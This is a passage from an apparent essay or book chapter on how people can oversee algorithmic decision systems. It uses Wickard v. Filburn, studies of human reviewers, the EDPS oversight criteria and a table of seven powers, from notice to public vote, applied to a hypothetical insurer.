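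The chapter also gives a real example of how little a caseworker may be able to do about such choices when a form's designer has already decided which facts can count. An American program for assessing disabled people's need for a carer asked about foot problems. One assessor recorded that a person had none because the person was an amputee.

In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis described the same shift, in which discretion moved from caseworkers to the designers of computer systems. Similarly, douek argues that platforms make their main moderation choices before anyone sees a post. If they are right, a rule that requires a person to handle each case leaves that person few of the important choices.

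Whether a government may take charge of individually trivial acts is a separate legal question, which a famous case about wheat answered. An Ohio farmer named Filburn had permission to grow 11.1 acres of wheat for the 1941 harvest but sowed 23. The government penalized him $117.11 for the extra 239 bushels. Filburn usually fed part of his crop to his animals, and he argued that Congress's power over trade between the states didn't extend to wheat for use on the farm.

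In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the US Supreme Court sided with the government. A farmer who grows wheat for the farm's own use doesn't buy it on the market, which lowers demand. One farmer's contribution may be trivial, but the Court found that all such farmers together had a substantial influence on the price. The amount of wheat that farmers used at home varied by more than 20% of average production.

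The law in that case worked much like a trigger. Quotas took effect only when the supply of wheat was likely to exceed a normal year's consumption and exports by more than 35%. The secretary of agriculture then had to hold a vote among the farmers subject to the quota, and suspend the quota if more than a third voted against it. In May 1941, 81% voted in favour. The law also exempted farms with 15 acres of wheat or less, presumably because policing them wasn't worth the effort.

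The decision established that Congress may act on a combined total but didn't require it to, and the justices expressly left the plan's wisdom and fairness to Congress. The decision remains controversial. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, objects in *Wickard v. Filburn (1942)* that it removed the limits on Congress's power to manage economic life. Sikkenga notes in *Wickard v. Filburn* that the Supreme Court didn't strike down another major federal law for exceeding that power until 1995.

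That is a fair warning for anyone who designs a trigger, because almost any activity has a large effect if one counts enough people. A regulator therefore needs a reason for adding particular acts together. In Filburn's case, the reason was that thousands of farmers affected the same market. Adding the retailer's 2 billion prices together is easier to justify, because a single policy sets them all.

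### What case reviewers can do

Governments have mostly responded to these problems by adding human reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasised officials' freedom to overrule it, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

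Green concluded that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption behind these policies. In London, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States did overrule software, but often to detain people it had recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of the software's output didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people more likely to trust bad advice.

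Some of the evidence is positive. Staff who used child welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of its errors. Asking people to make a preliminary judgement before they see the software's recommendation can also help. But Green expects such improvements to have limits, because organisations often adopt software that predicts better than their employees do and then ask those employees to find its mistakes.

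Green's other criticism would apply even if reviewers were perfect. They could correct inaccurate outputs, but they couldn't decide whether the agency should use the software at all. Their presence may also protect the people who did decide from blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed careless detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for the use of such an unreliable system.

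The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists four things reviewers need in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), drawing on earlier research. Reviewers must have a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, and real freedom to overrule it. They must also have what the EDPS calls fitting intentions, meaning that they want to prevent harm and treat people fairly.

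Many advisers in Polish job centres lacked that freedom. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they would get. Advisers could change the category in principle, but many were too busy to consider it properly, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

It is harder to ensure that reviewers have the right intentions. The EDPS describes an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. An insurer's reviewers could therefore have the time, information and authority to reverse a denial but still be reluctant to, because denials save the company money.

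A body that oversees a whole policy needs the same four things. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group that could consider the method as a whole but had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

Green would move the main human decision to an earlier stage. An agency would have to justify its use of the software in writing, with evidence that any human reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report, discuss it at an open council meeting and get the council's approval.

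Requiring approval before a system starts is stronger than the monitoring Engin and colleagues propose, because it can stop a policy before it harms anyone. But Green would require approval only when individual decisions have high stakes. A system that takes a little from each of a million people could still start without approval, and someone would have to measure its total effect afterwards.

### Errors and choices

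The right response to an alarm depends largely on its cause. Suppose the insurer's wrongful denials rose because a large hospital group introduced a new form and the software can no longer find the diagnosis on it. Nobody wanted this, and engineers may be able to fix it in a few days. A committee could usefully ask why the insurer didn't notice sooner, but it would have no reason to hold a vote, since nobody disputes that the software should be able to read the forms.

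Suppose instead that the insurer made the cut-off stricter to reduce spending. The change saves 30 million dollars a year, mostly on treatment that patients don't need, and wrongly denies another 5,000 requests. Engineers can estimate both figures, but deciding whether the savings justify the denials requires a value judgment, as it did with the moderation cut-off.

The same event can involve both a technical fault and a choice. The engineers repairing the form reader may find that they can recover more diagnoses only by letting the software guess, which would approve some treatments by mistake. A company also has a reason to describe a profitable choice as a technical fault once someone discovers it. Records of who changed the settings, and when, would help an outsider tell the difference. If the insurer learned of the fault in January and left it alone until the alarm in October, it chose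 to let the fault continue, however it began.

An error can justify a temporary stop while engineers repair it. After the repair, people outside the company have little reason to keep control. When the problem is a contested choice, a stop only postpones the decision, and someone with the authority to make it still has to.

### Seven possible powers

Human authority over a policy can mean anything from a right to receive information to a vote on whether the policy should exist. The table lists seven powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, as they might apply to the insurer.

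| Power | What the insurer must do | Who could hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Report the alarm and the figures behind it | A regulator, the insurer's board or the public |
| Explanation | State what changed, why, and who approved it | A regulator or a legislative committee |
| Independent review | Open its files and settings to outsiders | Auditors chosen by the regulator |
| Approval of changes | Get permission before it alters the settings | A regulator, or an elected council for a city's own software |
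| Suspension | Stop using the software for some or all decisions | A regulator or court, or a named executive in an emergency |
| Rollback | Restore an earlier version | A regulator or court, or the same executive |
| Public vote | Accept the voters' decision on the policy | A legislature, or the people affected |

Giving notice takes almost no work, because the auditors already have the figures, and the insurer's executives can then no longer say they didn't know. An explanation takes more work and may reveal business secrets. Either may be enough when the problem is an honest mistake, but an insurer that profits from denials can publish a plausible explanation and carry on as before.

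An independent review can check the explanation. Reviewers would compare samples of 6,100 requests from before and after the increase, which would require reading nearly 1,000 denials. At an hour per file, one person could do this in about half a year, a modest amount of work for investigating 5,000 wrongful denials a year. The reviewers may also need technical experts to examine the settings, and patients' medical files would need protection.

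Requiring approval can do harm by delaying good changes. If a repair would prevent 100 wrongful denials a week and the regulator takes six weeks to approve it, the delay causes 600 wrongful denials. If the regulator exempts small changes, it would be better to compare each new setting with the last one it approved. Otherwise, the insurer might make the cut-off one point stricter ten times in a row without approval. It would also be better to let the insurer make urgent repairs first and report them afterwards.

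Suspension has a more obvious drawback, because it stops the software's benefits along with its harms. If the software approves 800,000 of the insurer's million yearly requests without human help, turning it off for a month would leave staff with about 67,000 more requests to read. At 20 minutes each, this would keep about 140 people busy for the month, and patients who would have had an immediate answer would have to wait. Engin and colleagues acknowledge that a government can also fail the public by refusing to use a capable system.

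This is a serious objection to suspending everything, but the regulator rarely needs to do that. It could let the software keep approving requests and have clinicians decide the other 200,000 a year without seeing the software's advice. Some policies also have no neutral alternative. A platform that turns off its ranking rule still has to show posts in some order, and a retailer still has to charge something for milk. Whoever orders a suspension therefore has to choose a replacement and should compare it with the suspended policy.

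Rollback restores the version in use before the problem began. The insurer must have kept a copy that still works with current forms and medical rules, and the insurer loses any improvements made since. Engin and colleagues warn that a government can build a system so deeply into public services that later governments can't realistically reverse it. Buyers should therefore ask for a working fallback before the purchase, when they can still make it a condition of the contract.

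Suspending or rolling back a policy doesn't repair past harm. The retailer could refund its customers fairly easily. The insurer could reopen old denials, but some patients will have gone without treatment for months. Restoring the platform's old ranking rule won't give people the opinions they would otherwise have had, and they may keep following accounts they found under the newer rule.

A public vote gives people the power over rule-makers that Holmes had in mind, but the result depends on who can vote. The wheat law was partly meant to raise the price of wheat, yet only the farmers subject to the quota could vote on it, not the people who bought bread. Majorities can also neglect minorities. The benefit software in the earlier example paid 900,000 households one dollar more a month and 100,000 households nine dollars less. If every household voted for its own interest, the policy would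 win by nine to one.

Votes also take time, so they suit general principles better than settings that need frequent adjustment. A legislature can reasonably decide whether shops may use personal data to set prices, as New York City's council did, but it would be a poor judge of whether this month's cut-off should be 80 or 82.

### Slow and biased committees

Committees can be slow, prejudiced or self-interested, and Green's evidence about judges suggests that human involvement sometimes makes decisions less fair. But those judges were ruling on particular defendants. A committee that sets a cut-off usually doesn't know whose case it will affect, and the software then applies the same cut-off to everyone. The committee can still choose a rule that disadvantages a group, but an auditor can test one rule more easily than thousands of separate judgements. Most of the research concerns people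 who review single cases, so how well committees would do is still uncertain.

Delay matters most when harm is growing every day. One solution is to let a single official suspend a policy immediately, and require a committee to confirm the decision within, say, two weeks. An official who stops a useful system without good reason would soon have to defend that decision.

### Governments and the news feed

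Authority over ranking is more dangerous than authority over insurance claims. A government that can suspend a ranking rule could do so just before an election because the rule helps its opponents. In the United States, such an order might be unconstitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display, and in what order, as expression that the First Amendment protects. The Court left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

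Engin and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that large-scale data collection and automated decisions can become tools for controlling information. But they consider the state the only institution that currently has all the features legitimate authority requires, including a democratic mandate, while a platform ultimately answers to its shareholders. Keeping the government out leaves power over ranking with a few executives, whom the public can't remove.

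The weaker powers partly avoid this problem. A law could require a platform to publish the measured effects of its ranking rule and let independent researchers examine the rule, without letting any official decide which opinions should appear first. Suspension could require a court order and a reason unrelated to anyone's political views, such as evidence that the platform had falsified its measurements. This would probably leave some harmful ranking rules in place for longer, but that seems better than letting ministers control what appears in the news feed.

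### Approval without understanding

A committee may also approve whatever it receives. Before the 2008 financial crisis, international rules known as Basel II required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. As Engin and colleagues recount, regulators often lacked the technical capacity to check whether the models did what the banks claimed. A committee that meets twice a year to consider a long report on the insurer's software could easily have the same problem. Its approval might even make matters worse, because the insurer could cite it whenever a patient complained.

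The committee's options depend partly on how the insurer presents the choice. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways a driver might use a route planner: only accepting or rejecting a single route, choosing between several finished routes, or working with the planner throughout, from when to leave to where to stop. Greater involvement reveals more about how the system reached its result but also makes it harder to say who was responsible for that result.

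A committee that receives one finished cut-off has no alternatives to choose from. It would do better with three, each with estimates of wrongful denials, unnecessary treatments and waiting times. Its members don't need to understand the code to choose between them, but they do need someone independent to check the estimates. If they helped design the settings from the beginning, they would understand them better, but they would also share responsibility for any failure and would be badly placed to investigate it.

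The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that the overseers may fail. Organisations would have to justify their systems in writing. Several overseers would decide together, and they would serve limited terms so that they didn't grow too close to the company. Courts could hear complaints about the overseers as well as the software.

A regulator could also test the committee. Airports test security screeners by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage and telling the screeners afterwards whether they missed any. Similarly, the regulator could occasionally send the committee a proposal with a deliberate flaw, such as an estimate that leaves out patients who gave up on their requests. If the committee approves most of these proposals, the regulator will know that the committee's approval is very weak evidence that a real proposal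 is sound.
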